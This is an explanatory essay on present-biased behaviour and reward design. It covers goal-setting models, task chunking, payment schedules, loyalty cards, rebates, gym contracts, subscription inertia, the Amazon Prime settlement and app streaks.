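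The paper concludes that a designer can't exploit people who discount in these ways. That goes further than the theorem, which covers only the amount of progress and again ignores the money saved. Take 100 days, k = 0.1, α = 2 and a reward of 1. The best reachable goal is 6.01, and the user reaches it with an effort of 0.86. If the designer sets the goal slightly higher, the user quits with about 27 days to go, having made progress of 1.85 with an effort of 0.06. The designer gets that progress without paying the reward. In this model, the unpaid progress can never exceed about 42% of the progress from the best reachable goal, but a designer who doesn't need the other 58%, or can't afford it, could still be tempted to set the goal too high.

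Akagi and Kurashima say it is unclear why the models disagree. They suggest that β and δ allow short-term and long-term discounting to vary separately, whereas k controls both. The formulas point to a more specific reason, which is the moment when the user is most likely to quit.

In the day-by-day model, the user values the reward at only β times its full value, even on the final day. If β is 0.5 or less and α = 2, the final day is the hardest one to get through, so a reachable goal must be low enough that the user still continues that day. The designer can set a much higher goal if she accepts that the user will quit before the last few days, and she gains more from the earlier days than she loses from those last few.

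With hyperbolic discounting, a user values the reward at almost its full worth near the deadline, so the final stretch is comparatively easy. The hardest moment comes earlier, 2.73/k before the deadline, when more than half of the work remains. If she quits then, that work never gets done, and raising the goal can't make up for the loss.

Which model applies may depend on how people keep track of what they do. Akagi and colleagues recommend the day-by-day model when people decide in chunks, for instance when a smartwatch reports a total at the end of each day, and the continuous model for less divided work, such as a student spending eight hours on an assignment. By that standard, step counters and daily app goals fit the day-by-day model, in which unreachable goals can be effective. But the choice of chunk is an assumption, and the β–δ model's results depend on how long "now" lasts.

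The most recent paper, *A Tractable Continuous-Time Model for Designing Interventions for Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Akagi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), softens the claim that unreachable goals never work. It extends the continuous model to generalized hyperbolic discounting, a broad family of curves that includes the exponential and the hyperbolic. It derives the best goals with and without exploitative rewards and identifies conditions under which exploitative rewards are ineffective, but it does not prove that they fail across the whole family.

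No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction on people. Akagi and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that few studies deal with goals and reward schedules for this kind of task, and even fewer test their effects on people. They call the lack of data a significant limitation and say they plan to run experiments.

A fairly simple trial could distinguish between the models. An experimenter would offer the same reward for goals of different heights and record the day on which each participant stopped. If the day-by-day model is right, strongly biased people whose goal is slightly too high will work until the last day and then fail to finish. If the hyperbolic model is right, they will stop well before the last day, and at about the same time before the deadline whether the task lasts two months or six. The trial would also have to separate people who quit for reasons other than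 present bias, since none of these models allows for unexpected events.

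## One large reward or many small ones

In the progress model, each goal has a single payment at the deadline. A designer can instead divide the work into steps or spread the same money over several payments. Either change can determine whether a present-biased user finishes, even if total effort and total reward stay the same.

### Cutting the work into steps

Kleinberg and Oren worked out the best way to divide a task for a population of naive users. The task takes effort c and earns a reward r at the end. δ is 1, and β is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a quarter of users have a β above 0.75 and half are above 0.5. Each step falls in its own period, so only the current step counts in full.

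Suppose the effort c is 3 and the reward r is 4. If the task is a single step, all the effort is immediate and the reward feels like 4β. Only the 25% of users with β of at least 0.75 do the task.

Now the designer cuts the task in two, with effort x in the first step and 3 − x in the second. At the second step, a user compares 3 − x with 4β, so she goes on if

β ≥ (3 − x)/4.

At the first step, she compares x + β(3 − x) with 4β, so she starts if

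β ≥ x/(1 + x).

A bigger first step raises the threshold for starting and lowers the threshold for continuing. Users have to meet both, so the designer does best by making them equal. That gives x² + 2x − 3 = 0, so x = 1. Both thresholds are then 0.5, and 50% of users finish.

With k steps, the share who finish under the best split is (1 − c/r)^(1/k). In the example, this share is 71% with four steps and 87% with ten. The four steps take 0.41, 0.59, 0.83 and 1.17 units of effort. They can get harder because less work remains after each one, while the reward stays the same. The level of present bias that would make a user quit is the same at every step, so everyone who starts also finishes.

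Other splits do worse. With two equal steps of 1.5, 40% of users finish. With a first step of 0.5 and a second of 2.5, 67% start but only 37.5% finish, so 29% do the first step without getting the reward.

An even spread of β from 0 to 1 includes far more people with a very strong bias than the pooled estimates suggest. If β instead ran evenly from 0.5 to 1, averaging 0.75, half of users would finish the task in one step and all would finish it in two.

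Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, extended the idea to task graphs, where a user who has done one chunk of work may still switch to another route. For work on the route that takes the least total effort, the best chunks again start easy and get harder. With two chunks, the first should take (1 − β)/(2 − β) of the effort, which makes the user treat the whole piece of work as if her β were β(2 − β). For example, a user with β = 0.5 should do a third of the work first, and she will treat the whole as if her β were 0.75.

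Halpern and Saraf think of chunks as suggestions, such as a to-do list that breaks up "mailing books" into gathering the books, packing them and driving to the post office. Grading an early draft is stronger than a suggestion, because students who skip the draft lose marks. A suggestion works only if the user takes the chunks one at a time, because someone who still sees one tedious trip to the post office will feel all the effort at once.

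They also assume that stopping and restarting takes no effort, and point out that if each step added a fixed amount of effort, there would be a best number of steps. If each extra step in the example above added 0.1 of effort, the best number would be eight, with 72% finishing. With eleven steps, the total effort would equal the reward and almost nobody would finish.

### Dividing the payment

A reward schedule splits both the work and the money into parts. Akagi and colleagues looked for the schedule that produces the most progress in a fixed number of periods with a fixed total reward, provided the user collects every payment. Each payment has its own goal and date, and the user learns about the next payment only after earning the current one.

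With α = 2 and δ = 1, the best payment schedule depends on β alone. One payment at the end is best if β is at least 0.5, and a payment every period is best if β is at most √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For values between these, the best interval between payments is roughly β²/(1 − 2β) periods, up to the length of the task. This interval is about 6 periods at β = 0.48 and 12 at β = 0.49.

A user who is paid daily does all the work for each payment right away but values the payment at only β times its amount. She therefore works only until the day's effort equals β times the day's pay. With one distant payment she agrees to do much more, but she can also postpone the work, which she can't do when paid daily. If her β is low, she postpones so much that the designer has to set a low goal.

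The table compares the two extremes for 100 days and a total reward of 1. The user's net gain is the reward minus her true effort.

| β | Progress, one payment | Progress, daily payments | Net gain, one payment | Net gain, daily payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 4.47 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 5.48 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 4.49 | 6.32 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 7.97 | 7.07 | −0.27 | 0.50 |
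| 0.6 | 9.98 | 7.75 | −0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 9.99 | 8.66 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

At β = 0.2, daily payments produce more than three times as much progress as a single payment, and more than twice the 1.88 that the same user would make towards the best unreachable goal. Therefore, only a designer who hopes to keep the money has a reason to deceive her.

The designer's and the user's interests diverge when β is 0.5 or higher. At 0.75, a single payment gets the designer 15% more progress than daily payments, but the user loses 0.10 instead of gaining 0.25. Daily payments can't leave her with a loss in this model, because she never puts in more than β times what she is paid. The progress itself may be worth something to her, though. If the task is exercise, better health might make up for the loss.

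These results change if δ is below 1. Akagi and Kurashima found that a smaller δ shortens the best interval between payments, and that with α = 2 and δ of 0.6 or less, paying every period is best whatever the value of β. By their formula, the best interval for a user with β = 0.75 is the whole task when δ is 1, about seven periods when δ is 0.99, and three when δ is 0.95.

They conclude that a designer needs to measure δ accurately. Accuracy matters if a period is a month or a year, but less if it is a day. An annual δ of 0.95 is a daily δ of about 0.9999, so the best interval for the same user is roughly two months. In a three-month walking programme, one payment and two would then work almost equally well.

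### If the discount curve is smooth

The continuous-time models support a simpler rule, which is to pay as often as possible. For users who discount hyperbolically, Akagi and colleagues proved in 2025 that equal payments at equal intervals are best (with α = 2), and that more payments always bring more progress. With 100 days, a total reward of 1 and k = 0.1 per day, a user makes progress of 6.01 with one payment, 8.66 with ten and 9.77 with a hundred. As the number of payments grows, her progress approaches 10, however steeply she discounts. In July 2026, they extended these results to the wider family of generalized hyperbolic curves.

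Much of this disagreement comes from how the models treat very short delays, which also made them differ on unreachable goals. With a smooth discount curve, giving the reward promptly removes the bias, but in the day-by-day model a prompt reward still counts for only β of its value.

The two models also differ in what the user keeps. In the day-by-day model, daily payments leave her with a net gain equal to 1 − β of the money. In the continuous model, as payments become very frequent, she works at an even pace of 0.1 a day and her total effort approaches 1, the entire reward. Her net gain therefore falls toward zero, compared with 0.14 under a single payment. Very frequent payments remove the effect of her bias, so she accepts any goal that is just worth the money, and the designer sets that goal.

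For a user with average present bias, a single payment is best in one model, and as many payments as possible is best in the other. The best-known studies of people don't show which model is right, because they are about how effort changes as a reward gets closer.

### Ten coffees and a free one

In the 1930s, the psychologist Clark Hull found that rats in a straight runway ran faster as they neared the food, a pattern he called the goal gradient. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) looked for the same pattern among customers of a university café who got a free coffee after buying ten. Customers could earn only one stamp per visit, and hidden serial numbers on the stamps let the researchers work out when they had bought each coffee.

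The researchers collected 949 completed coffee loyalty cards, covering nearly 10,000 purchases. The gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the start of a card to the end. The average card took 24.6 days to fill, whereas at the initial pace it would have taken 29.4. After earning a free coffee, customers slowed down, then sped up again as they got closer to the next one.

Completed cards come only from people who didn't quit, so Kivetz and colleagues bought back 73 unfinished cards for $4 each plus a 1% chance of $100. They also paid 42 customers to carry a card that recorded purchases but earned no coffee. With these comparisons and statistical controls, they ruled out habit and worries about the card expiring as explanations. In a second setting, people who rated songs online for gift certificates visited more often, rated more songs per visit and persisted longer as they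 got closer to earning a certificate.

Present bias could produce this pattern, since a free coffee tomorrow is worth more than one in three weeks. It can't explain another of their results. Some customers received a card with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped, so they still had to buy ten coffees. According to Columbia Business School, the median time to fill this card was 10 days, compared with 15 for the ordinary ten-stamp card. The reward and the number of purchases needed were the same for both cards, so no value of β or δ predicts a difference. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that people respond to the proportion of the card left to fill, which at the start was 100% for the ordinary card and 83% for the twelve-space card.

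Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze tested the same kind of head start at a car wash in 2006. They handed out 300 loyalty cards, each requiring eight washes. Customers redeemed 34% of the ten-space cards that came with two stamps, but only 19% of the plain eight-space cards. A designer can therefore raise completion at no cost, without adding a reward.

If customers' pace depended only on the proportion of the card they had filled, replacing one ten-stamp card with two five-stamp cards would not raise the average pace, because customers would start slowly and speed up twice. This rule can't hold at every scale, and Kivetz and colleagues expect it to apply only within a reasonable range. Their study doesn't show which option would sell more coffee.

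The goal gradient is also less universal than the coffee cards suggest. Jang, Urminsky and Goswami (2023), in *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve*, list early laboratory studies that did not find it in people, including one that measured how fast people walked towards food or money. Later studies did find it in physical exertion, the pursuit of badges on online forums and loyalty to online games, but they didn't repeat the café experiment.

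Jang and colleagues also separated completing a goal from receiving the reward, which usually happen together, and found that the timing of each independently affected people's choices. This makes β harder to measure, because someone who takes a smaller sum now may do so partly to get the matter finished. Jang and colleagues cite a study of people who chose a smaller cheque immediately over a larger one two weeks later. About half still hadn't cashed it by the time the larger one would have arrived.

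Early payment may also change how people feel about the work. Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach reported experiments in which people who received a bonus sooner enjoyed the activity itself more. Neither discounting model allows for this, since both treat the effort as fixed regardless of when the reward comes.

### Prompt payment for a delayed cost

Prompt rewards help a user when the effort comes first, because they offset her tendency to undervalue what comes later. When the downsides come later, the same rewards can keep her in an activity she would rather quit.

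Suppose the viewer with β = 1/2, for whom tomorrow's lost sleep of 4 feels like 2, no longer enjoys the videos. If the app gives her a reward worth 2.5 immediately, she stays and ends up worse off by 1.5. If it promises the same reward for tomorrow morning, the reward feels like 1.25 and she goes to bed. This short delay protects her because β now discounts the reward and the lost sleep equally, so she stays only if the reward is worth at least 4.

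Akagi and colleagues (2024) recommend fitting the reward plan to each person's present bias. For a user with β = 0.2, this would mean daily payments and a net gain of 0.80. But a designer who has measured the user's β can also calculate which unreachable goal gets the most unpaid work out of the user.

An app might be able to measure a user's β without her cooperation. In the progress model, the percentage of a 100-day task that she does on the first day is almost exactly her β (about 0.75% if β is 0.75). Real step counts are much noisier, but an app that records them for months would have plenty of data.

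A designer can also skip the measurement. If everyone gets the same daily payment for the daily goal that suits β = 0.5, all users with a β of 0.5 or more reach it every day. Their total progress is 7.07, and they keep half the money as a net gain. Users with a stronger bias never start, so they waste no effort. However, the users with weaker bias make up to 29% less progress than they would with a single payment, so a designer who cares only about progress may not want to use this scheme.

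## Rebates, gym contracts and subscriptions that earn from non-use

Shops make offers much like the one Alice's family made. With a mail-in rebate, the buyer pays the full price, sends in a form with the receipt and gets part of the money back weeks later. Suppose the form takes effort worth $10 and the rebate is $15. In the shop, both are in the future, so to a naive buyer with β = 1/2 the rebate feels worth ½ × (15 − 10) = $2.50, and she would pay up to that much extra for a product that comes with it. At home, the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the $15 is still weeks away and feels like $7.50. So she never sends the form, and the seller keeps both the rebate and whatever extra she paid.

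A buyer with β above 2/3 does send the form, which costs the seller $15. If the seller adds $2.50 to everyone's price, the scheme loses money once more than one buyer in six claims the rebate. Scott Gilpatric's *Slippage in Rebate Programs and Present-Biased Preferences* (2009) models a market in which rebates can still be profitable when buyers differ in present bias but value the product equally. The usual explanation for rebates is price discrimination, in which bargain hunters do the paperwork and everyone else pays more. That explanation doesn't apply here because it requires buyers who value the product differently.

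Claim rates in real markets are low. *Unintended Consequences* (Mercer and Taha, 2015) cites trade estimates that buyers claim about 40% of rebates on consumer electronics and 10% to 30% of $10 to $20 rebates on $100 software. Some buyers who don't claim never meant to, and the offer didn't mislead them. But managers of rebate-processing centres estimated that more than half of unclaimed rebates belonged to people who had intended to claim them.

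### Why the form stays in the drawer

Mercer and Taha begin with a choice between two similar DVD players, one at $69.99 and one at $79.99 with a $20 rebate. They expect most people to choose the second and then fail to claim the rebate. The simple model can't produce that result. A buyer abandons the form only if its effort exceeds β times the rebate. In the shop, she therefore expects a net gain of at most 1 − β times the rebate, and she discounts that gain by β because it is in the future. So the most she would pay for a rebate she later fails to claim is β(1 − β) times its value. That is never more than a quarter of the rebate, or $5 here, and the second player costs $10 more upfront.

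Postponement can explain the choice if something can go wrong in the meantime. Suppose β is 0.75, the form takes only $4 of effort, the deadline is thirty days away and the receipt has a 2% chance of being lost each day. In the shop, the buyer plans to send the form tomorrow, which feels worth 0.75 × 0.98 × (20 − 4) = $11.76, so she pays the extra $10. The next day, sending it now feels worth 0.75 × 20 − 4 = $11, while sending it tomorrow still feels worth $11.76. She waits until the last day, when there is a 45% chance that the receipt is gone. On average, she loses $1.27 by choosing the more expensive player. Without present bias, she would have sent the form at once.

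Mercer and Taha describe an experiment with cinema tickets in which about half of the people who said they forgot their rebate had first put off claiming it. Forgetting and procrastination made each other worse here, though they are often treated as rival explanations.

People also overestimate how likely they are to follow through. In another experiment in the same review, buyers who chose a product with a rebate put their chance of claiming it at 94%, but 69% did. *Everyone believes in redemption* (Tasoff and Letzler, 2014) found a gap of 49 percentage points between expected and actual claims for a mail-in form. The study tested three remedies. Telling people how many in an earlier group had claimed narrowed the gap by 7 points, and reminding them of the deadline narrowed it by 8, but neither effect was statistically significant. Making the form easier to submit narrowed the gap by 26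 points, because more people sent it in. None of the remedies significantly changed how likely people thought they were to claim.

In an earlier account of the work, *Everyone Believes In Redemption*, Letzler and Tasoff (2012) reported that claims rose and fell with the payment and the effort required, while people's expectations of claiming hardly changed. Present bias alone does not easily explain this. A naive person in the β–δ model wrongly expects to weigh effort and reward fairly, but her forecast still takes effort into account, so a longer form should make her less confident that she will claim. Tasoff and Letzler suspect that people barely think about the effort when they make the forecast.

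Two findings on warnings support them. When Mercer and Taha told some of their 549 participants that only about 30% of buyers claim such rebates, those participants became more willing to buy the product, apparently because people think they are better than average. But when other researchers listed the five steps needed to claim, about a fifth of those who had chosen the rebate switched to the product without one. A field experiment by Matthias Rodemeier also suggests that effort matters. According to Bocconi University, making customers claim a discount instead of applying it automatically cut redemption by about 25 percentage points, and customers didn't consider the effort of claiming when they decided whether to buy.

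### Paying for visits that don't happen

Gym members can put off two tasks, exercising and cancelling. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members could choose a monthly contract that renewed automatically or an annual contract that expired. At the two larger clubs, they could also buy ten visits for $100.

Gym members who joined on a monthly contract without an employer's subsidy paid an average of $75.26 a month over their first six months and went 4.36 times a month. They paid $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 with the pass, and 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, they overpaid by an average of $614 out of $1,423.

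Overpaying doesn't prove that the members were naive. A sophisticated person might choose a flat fee because a visit that costs nothing at the door is harder to skip. But someone who chose it for this reason would know roughly how often they would go. When DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people in a shopping mall, those who used a gym expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, while members in the club data averaged 4.17 visits. The comparison is rough because the survey was small and didn't sample the clubs' own members.

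Sophistication also does not explain how long members took to leave. Monthly members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, at a cost of $187, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. Members who joined on monthly contracts were 17% more likely to still be enrolled after more than a year than those who joined on annual ones, even though they had paid extra for the freedom to leave.

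To see whether present bias could cause such delays, DellaVigna and Malmendier modelled a member who would save $1 a day by cancelling. The effort of cancelling is equivalent to losing about $15, but varies from day to day. A member without present bias cancels on any day when the effort is below about $15.40, which is more than half of days. A naive member with β = 0.7 expects to follow that rule from tomorrow, so she cancels today only if the effort is below 0.7 × 15.40, or about $10.80. The effort falls that low roughly once in two months, which matches the delay in the data. A sophisticated member with β = 0.8 waits about five days.

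The match is sensitive to the value of β. With the same formula, the naive member waits about three weeks if β = 0.75 and less than two days if β = 0.938. The clubs' fees also did not build up by the day. A member owed another month's fee unless she cancelled before the 10th of the month. On the 9th, a member who would save $30 a month compares $15 of effort today with 0.7 × (15 + 30) = $31.50 if she waits, so even a naive member should cancel then.

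A gym member might not cancel if she has lost track of the date, or if she still expects to start going. If she expects to make nine or ten visits next month, the membership looks like a bargain, so she has no reason to cancel and is only putting off the exercise.

DellaVigna and Malmendier also considered forgetting as an explanation. They objected that people who know they forget should avoid a contract that renews automatically, yet about nine in ten members with a flat fee chose the monthly contract, which does. Forgetting also doesn't explain why members overpay from the start. Pressure from sales staff could explain much of the pattern, but not members' inflated forecasts of their own attendance. One health insurance plan told its members that they could pay $6 a visit or take a monthly contract, and those who chose the monthly contract paid $10.31 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier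 favour overconfidence as the explanation, either about self-control or about efficiency in getting chores done, though their data can't separate the two.

### Setting prices for people who misjudge themselves

In a 2004 theory paper, the same two economists worked out which contracts a profit-seeking firm would offer such customers. The contract depends on whether the cost or the benefit of using the product comes first.

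Exercise takes time and effort now and brings its benefits later, so naive customers expect to do more of it than they will. Suppose each visit costs a gym $3, and a member expects to go 9.5 times a month but goes 4.17 times. If the gym stops charging her $3 a visit, she expects to save $28.50 a month and will accept a monthly fee that much higher. The gym gives up only $12.51 in visit charges, so it gains about $16 a month from her mistake. The theory therefore predicts that gyms will charge less for a visit than it costs them, and many gyms do charge members nothing per visit. Free entry also encourages members to go, which helps them even though the gym offers it for profit.

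Borrowing on a credit card has the opposite timing, and naive customers expect to borrow less than they will. Suppose a cardholder expects to carry a debt for two months but carries it for eight. If the bank lowers her initial fee by $20 and raises the interest by $5 a month, she expects to gain $10 but loses $20. The theory therefore predicts high prices for borrowing. Consistent with this, Grubb (2015), in *Overconfident Consumers in the Marketplace*, cites a finding that people choosing a card responded at least three times as strongly to a change in the introductory interest rate as to an equally costly change in the later rate.

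The third prediction is that contracts will renew automatically and take some effort to cancel. Naive customers hardly mind that effort when they sign up because they expect to cancel promptly.

### When quitting is the task

Under automatic renewal, customers keep paying until they cancel. Cancelling takes effort now and saves money later, so present bias delays it in the same way that it delays sending in a rebate form, which leaves customers without the payment if they never do it. Automatic renewal also lets a designer keep customers without promising them a reward.

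Researchers have difficulty telling people who want a service from people who haven't got round to cancelling it. To address this, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what happened at ten large American services when banks replaced customers' payment cards. Customers usually have to enter the new card's details to keep a subscription, so doing nothing ends it. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by 8 points a month around a card replacement.

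They then estimated what the services would have earned without inertia, the tendency to stay subscribed because cancelling takes action. In one version of their model, inertia comes from inattention, and the average subscriber is estimated to make an active decision in only 18% of months. In this version, inertia raises revenue by 87% on average, and by 14% to 230% depending on the service. At the service that depends most on inertia, subscriptions last 14.2 months on average, but would last 3.9 months if customers paid full attention. In the other version, people pay attention but find cancelling burdensome, and inertia raises revenue by 120% on average.

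Einav and colleagues can't tell from the card data whether people keep subscriptions because they aren't paying attention or because cancelling is a small chore, though they think inattention is probably more important. Present bias could cause either, by leading people to put off checking their bank statement or to avoid the chore, so a low attention figure isn't evidence against present bias. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) offers a theory without present bias, in which sellers choose the length of a free trial mainly for its effect on customers' attention.

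Their estimates assume that automatic renewal does not change who signs up. If customers foresee that they will be slow to cancel, some will not sign up, and the seller will gain much less from automatic renewal than the estimates suggest.

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this on 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. Each reader saw an offer for a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took up any subscription during the trial period by 35%. Fully naive readers would have expected to cancel in time, and so would have found the two kinds of trial equally attractive.

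Readers who did accept were slow to leave. Just after the trial, readers offered automatic renewal spent 20% to 38% more days as subscribers than the others, although they barely used the newspaper's website. The difference then shrank, and after a year it had reversed. Including the trial period, automatic renewal made readers 23% less likely to become subscribers at all. Miller and colleagues think the offer also gave some readers a lower opinion of the newspaper.

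An estimated 35% to 55% of readers cancel when they want to. The rest fail to cancel in 81% to 85% of the months when they want to, and at 85% such a reader makes between five and six unwanted payments on average. Between 83% and 92% of the readers who are slow to cancel know this about themselves.

That is far more self-knowledge than the gym study suggests, partly because DellaVigna and Malmendier had records only of people who joined, whereas Miller and colleagues could also count those who did not sign up. In the newspaper experiment, naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general. A seller can therefore earn a large share of its renewal revenue from naive customers even if most people foresee the problem.

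The 83% to 92% figure should be treated with some caution because the model classes each slow reader as either fully aware or fully unaware, while most people probably fall somewhere in between. A reader who expects to make two unwanted payments and makes six fits neither category. The awareness also concerns inertia of every kind, which may come from forgetfulness as well as present bias.

### Amazon Prime and the cancellation rule

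The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership programme. The agency alleged that Amazon enrolled people without their clear consent and then made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in customer refunds. The settlement treated low use as a sign of harm, with automatic refunds of up to $51 for customers who had joined through the disputed sign-up pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in a twelve-month period.

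In October 2024 the FTC also adopted a general "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The FTC has since taken public comments on whether to write a new rule. The law it used against Amazon, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, still requires online sellers to disclose their terms, get consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

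Making cancellation easy works well against procrastination. If leaving saves $1 a day and takes $15 of effort, a naive customer with β = 0.7 puts it off, because leaving tomorrow feels like 0.7 × (15 + 1) = $11.20, compared with $15 today. If it takes $2 of effort, she does it today, because leaving tomorrow feels like $2.10, compared with $2 today. But a cancel button doesn't help a customer who has forgotten that she subscribes. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the card-replacement study, Strulov-Shlain makes the general point that the remedy depends on why people don't cancel.

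Customers who forget to cancel need a prompt. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring customers to actively choose whether to renew every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue if the cause is inattention, and 48% if it is the effort of cancelling. They assume that prices and sign-ups stay the same, which is unlikely. The newspaper experiment suggests that some people who now refuse to subscribe would sign up if they trusted the service to let them cancel.

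### Whether competition protects customers

A firm that charges an honest price can lose customers to one that offers a rebate. Suppose a product costs $100 to supply, and a shop sells it for $110 with a $20 rebate that half of buyers claim. The shop breaks even. A rival that charges a plain $100 will lose every customer who expects to claim the rebate and finds the form a small bother, because they all think they are paying about $90. Only half of them claim it, and the extra money paid by the rest funds their discount. Grubb concludes that competition lowers the basic price of such contracts but doesn't remove the traps, because a firm that removed them would look more expensive.

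Competition for existing customers can also be weak, and letting them switch more often can make them stay longer. Suppose switching provider takes effort worth $15. A naive customer with β = 0.7 who can switch any day keeps putting it off unless the rival saves her more than about $6.43 a day. If she can switch only once a month, a saving of about $6.43 a month is enough, because putting it off means waiting a whole month.

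Daniel Gottlieb and Xingtan Zhang reached a more hopeful result in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2021) for contracts that spread a naive customer's consumption over many periods. They proved that the welfare loss from present bias disappears as the contract gets longer. A firm can keep postponing the unpleasant part of the deal, so only the last period suffers, and one period hardly matters in a long contract. The result holds even if customers are free to leave and the firm doesn't know how naive they are. It fails if the firm doesn't know how strong their present bias is, or if customers can deal with other firms at the same time.

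Both conditions are hard for a gym or a streaming service to meet, because it rarely knows a customer's β and can't stop her from borrowing elsewhere. In the gym data, though, the longer contract did serve customers better. People who joined by the year roughly broke even compared with paying per visit, while those who joined by the month lost $614. But the yearly contract also expired automatically, which DellaVigna and Malmendier credit with limiting the losses.

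## Streaks and daily rewards in apps

An app funded by advertising needs people to come back, whereas gyms and subscription services can earn money from customers who do nothing. Streaks give users a reason to return every day. A streak is a count of the consecutive days on which a user has done some small task, such as a language lesson, and it resets to zero after a missed day. Some apps attach prizes that grow with the count, as games do with daily check-in rewards, while others offer little more than the number. According to Scientific American's *Why Keeping a Streak Boosts Your Motivation*, two marketing researchers documented 101 apps with streaks, including Snapchat and the language app Duolingo.

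Many apps also sell or give away protection against missed days. Users get a freeze in advance to cover a missed day, while a repair restores the count afterwards. Users may get a repair by spending money or in-app currency, or by watching an advertisement, as the marketing researcher Jackie Silverman explained on *Choiceology*, a Charles Schwab podcast.

### Five visits and a prize

Suppose an app offers a prize worth 7 for visiting on five days in a row, starting today. Each visit costs 1, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. As in Kleinberg and Oren's model, the prize comes slightly later than the effort, so it always feels like 3.5. On the first day, the five visits feel like 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, so the user starts. The remaining visits feel like 2.5 on the second day, 2 on the third, 1.5 on the fourth and 1 on the fifth. She therefore has more reason to continue each day, and she finishes with a net gain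 of 2.

Alice's family got a free car wash because the hard job came second. Here the steps are equal, so every user willing to start (β of at least 1/3) also finishes, unless something unexpected happens.

The streak prize works largely because the visits must be on consecutive days, so putting off today's visit means losing the whole prize. Akerlof had no such reason to send his parcel on any particular day. If the app gave her 1.4 for each visit instead, on any days she liked, five visits would still earn her 7. But each reward would feel like 0.7 against an immediate effort of 1, so she would always plan to visit tomorrow and never do it. To get five separate visits, the app would have to give her 2 for each, or 10 in total, whereas a streak prize of 6 is enough.

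The fixed starting day matters for the same reason. If the user could start on any day, starting tomorrow would feel like a gain of ½ × (7 − 5) = 1, compared with 0.5 for starting today. A naive user would then keep putting off the first visit.

Check-in rewards usually pay something every day. If the app divides the prize of 7 into daily prizes of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the offer looks as good on the first day as the undivided prize. But by the fifth day, the remaining prize feels worth only 1, which equals the effort of visiting, so the user is barely willing to visit. A designer who wants the user to stay until the end will therefore save more of the prize for the last day, which is a small version of the choice between one large reward and many small ones.

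Rising rewards may also motivate people more than their size would suggest. *The Motivating Power of Streaks* describes six preregistered studies with 4,493 participants, in which people did more work for pay that rose with each consecutive task than for larger flat pay. According to Harvard Business Review's *To Motivate Workers, Reward Them for "Streaks"* (2025), the tasks included a simulated food delivery job and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The bonuses reset to their starting level after a break, and participants took fewer breaks. Solving one puzzle after another is different from opening an app once a day, so the result may not carry over to check-in rewards.

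### What a repair is worth

Now suppose the user misses the fourth day because of a power cut. The next day, the app lets her either start again from zero or pay to restore her count of three. If she starts again, she needs five visits, which feel like 3. If she pays for the repair, she needs only two, which feel like 1.5. She would therefore pay at most 1.5 for the repair today. A person without present bias would pay up to 3, because she would give full weight to the three future visits she avoids.

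Present bias thus lowers what the user will pay, but it can also make her need a repair more often. Suppose that on the fourth day she is tired, so the effort of a visit is 1.5 instead of the usual 1, and she knows that she can buy a repair tomorrow for 1.2. Visiting today and tomorrow feels like 1.5 + ½ × 1 = 2. Skipping today, then buying the repair and making both visits tomorrow, feels like ½ × (1.2 + 2) = 1.6. A person without the bias would compare 2.5 with 3.2 and visit today. The biased user skips and buys the repair the next day, which leaves her 0.7 worse off.

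This explanation works only if the streak leads to a prize. If a 200-day streak leads to no prize, repairing it saves the user no future visits, so the repair is worth nothing in the β–δ model. Yet INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes research in which almost half of participants were willing to do something undesirable, such as watch an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak.

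Present bias alone therefore can't explain paid repairs. Two other tendencies probably help explain them. Loss aversion makes people mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain, and attention to sunk costs makes them reluctant to waste effort they have already made. Both make past days affect the user's choice, but the β–δ model ignores those days. If she feels the loss of three visits today as twice the effort they took, she will pay up to 6 to get them back, whatever her β.

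### Inside Duolingo and Snapchat

Duolingo says it uses loss aversion. In an undated blog post, it notes that going from 2 days to 3 lengthens a streak by 50%, while going from 200 to 201 lengthens it by 0.5%. As a streak grows, the pleasure of adding a day fades, and the wish not to lose the streak becomes the stronger motive.

According to the same post, a new animation for extending a streak made new learners 1.7% more likely to be using Duolingo seven days later, and letting learners hold up to two freezes at a time raised the number active each day by 0.38%.

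The five-visit example suggests why permission to skip days can increase use. When a user's count is safe at three, the two remaining visits feel like 1.5 units of effort, and the prize feels worth 3.5. After a reset, all five visits feel like 3 units, so a slightly bad day is enough to put her off. Users can also buy freezes, and the post shows a button for refilling them for 400 gems, the app's currency.

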